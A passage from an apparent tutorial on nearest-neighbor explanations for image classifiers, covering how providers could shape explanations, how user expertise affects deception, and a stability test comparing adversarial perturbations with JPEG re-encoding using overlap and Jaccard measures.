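With post-hoc lookup, the bank could choose the second distance just to make its refusal look consistent, without changing any decision. In a neighbor vote, the same choice would also affect who receives a loan, so the bank could not adjust the explanation independently of its decisions. Bordt and colleagues analyze other kinds of explanation, but their concern about the provider's freedom to choose applies here too.

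How easily a user can be deceived also depends on their expertise. Vadillo and colleagues argue that almost any manipulation can deceive a user who knows nothing about the task. To deceive someone with moderate knowledge, the explanation has to fit the features they can recognize or the predicted class. To deceive an expert, the attacker needs an input or explanation that is truly ambiguous.

### A stability test

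An operator can measure how easily a neighbor list changes by comparing the effect of an attack with that of harmless re-encoding, such as saving the same picture as a high-quality JPEG.

1. Fix the encoder, the archive, the number of neighbors and the perturbation budget, such as 2/255 or 8/255. Choose a sample of queries that includes both correct and incorrect predictions.
2. Record the label and the identity of each neighbor for every unaltered query.
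3. Use the label-preserving objective to search for a perturbation within the budget that replaces as many neighbors as possible. Use many steps and several random starting points.
4. Re-encode each original picture, and separately add random noise within the same budget.
5. For every altered version, record whether the label stayed the same and how many of the original neighbors remain.

Two measures describe how much a list has changed. If A is the original list and B is the new one, both with k cases, then:

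overlap = (cases in both lists) / k

Jaccard similarity = (cases in both lists) / (different cases in the two lists combined)

For example, suppose the original list contains foxes 1 and 2 and coyotes 3, 4 and 5. After the attack, it contains coyotes 4, 5, 6 and 7 and fox 8. The label is coyote both times, by three votes to two and then by four to one. The lists share two cases, so the overlap is 2/5 = 0.4. Together they contain eight different cases, so the Jaccard similarity is 2/8 = 0.25. For lists of equal length, the two measures rank results the same way, but their values differ, so a report should state which one it uses.

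Suppose that saving the photograph as a JPEG preserves four of the five neighbors, an overlap of 0.8. The attack then changed the list considerably more than ordinary handling did. If the JPEG copy also had an overlap of 0.4, the list would be unstable even without an attacker, perhaps because many cases are nearly tied.

The operator should report the share of queries that kept their label and calculate the average overlap separately for those queries. Otherwise, attacks that change both the label and the neighbors could make label-preserving attacks look more effective than they are. It also helps to show people some of the replaced cases and ask whether the difference matters to them. Overlap ignores order, so a system that weights votes by rank needs a separate check of the ranking.

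Passing the test shows only that these attacks failed on these queries within this budget. A stronger attack might succeed, as happened with DkNN, and the result may no longer hold after the operator adds cases or updates the encoder. A stable list can also be useless as an explanation. A post-hoc lookup that showed the same five pictures for every query would get a perfect overlap score of 1, even though they had no effect on the label and might look nothing like the query.

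Visible resemblance therefore needs its own test with people, and *DisParQ* (2026) offers one possible design. Its 120 participants saw pictures illustrating a prototype beside a new image with four marked regions. They chose the region that matched the prototype or said that none did. The correct answer was the region where the model had located the prototype, so the score measures how well people can predict the model's match from its explanation.
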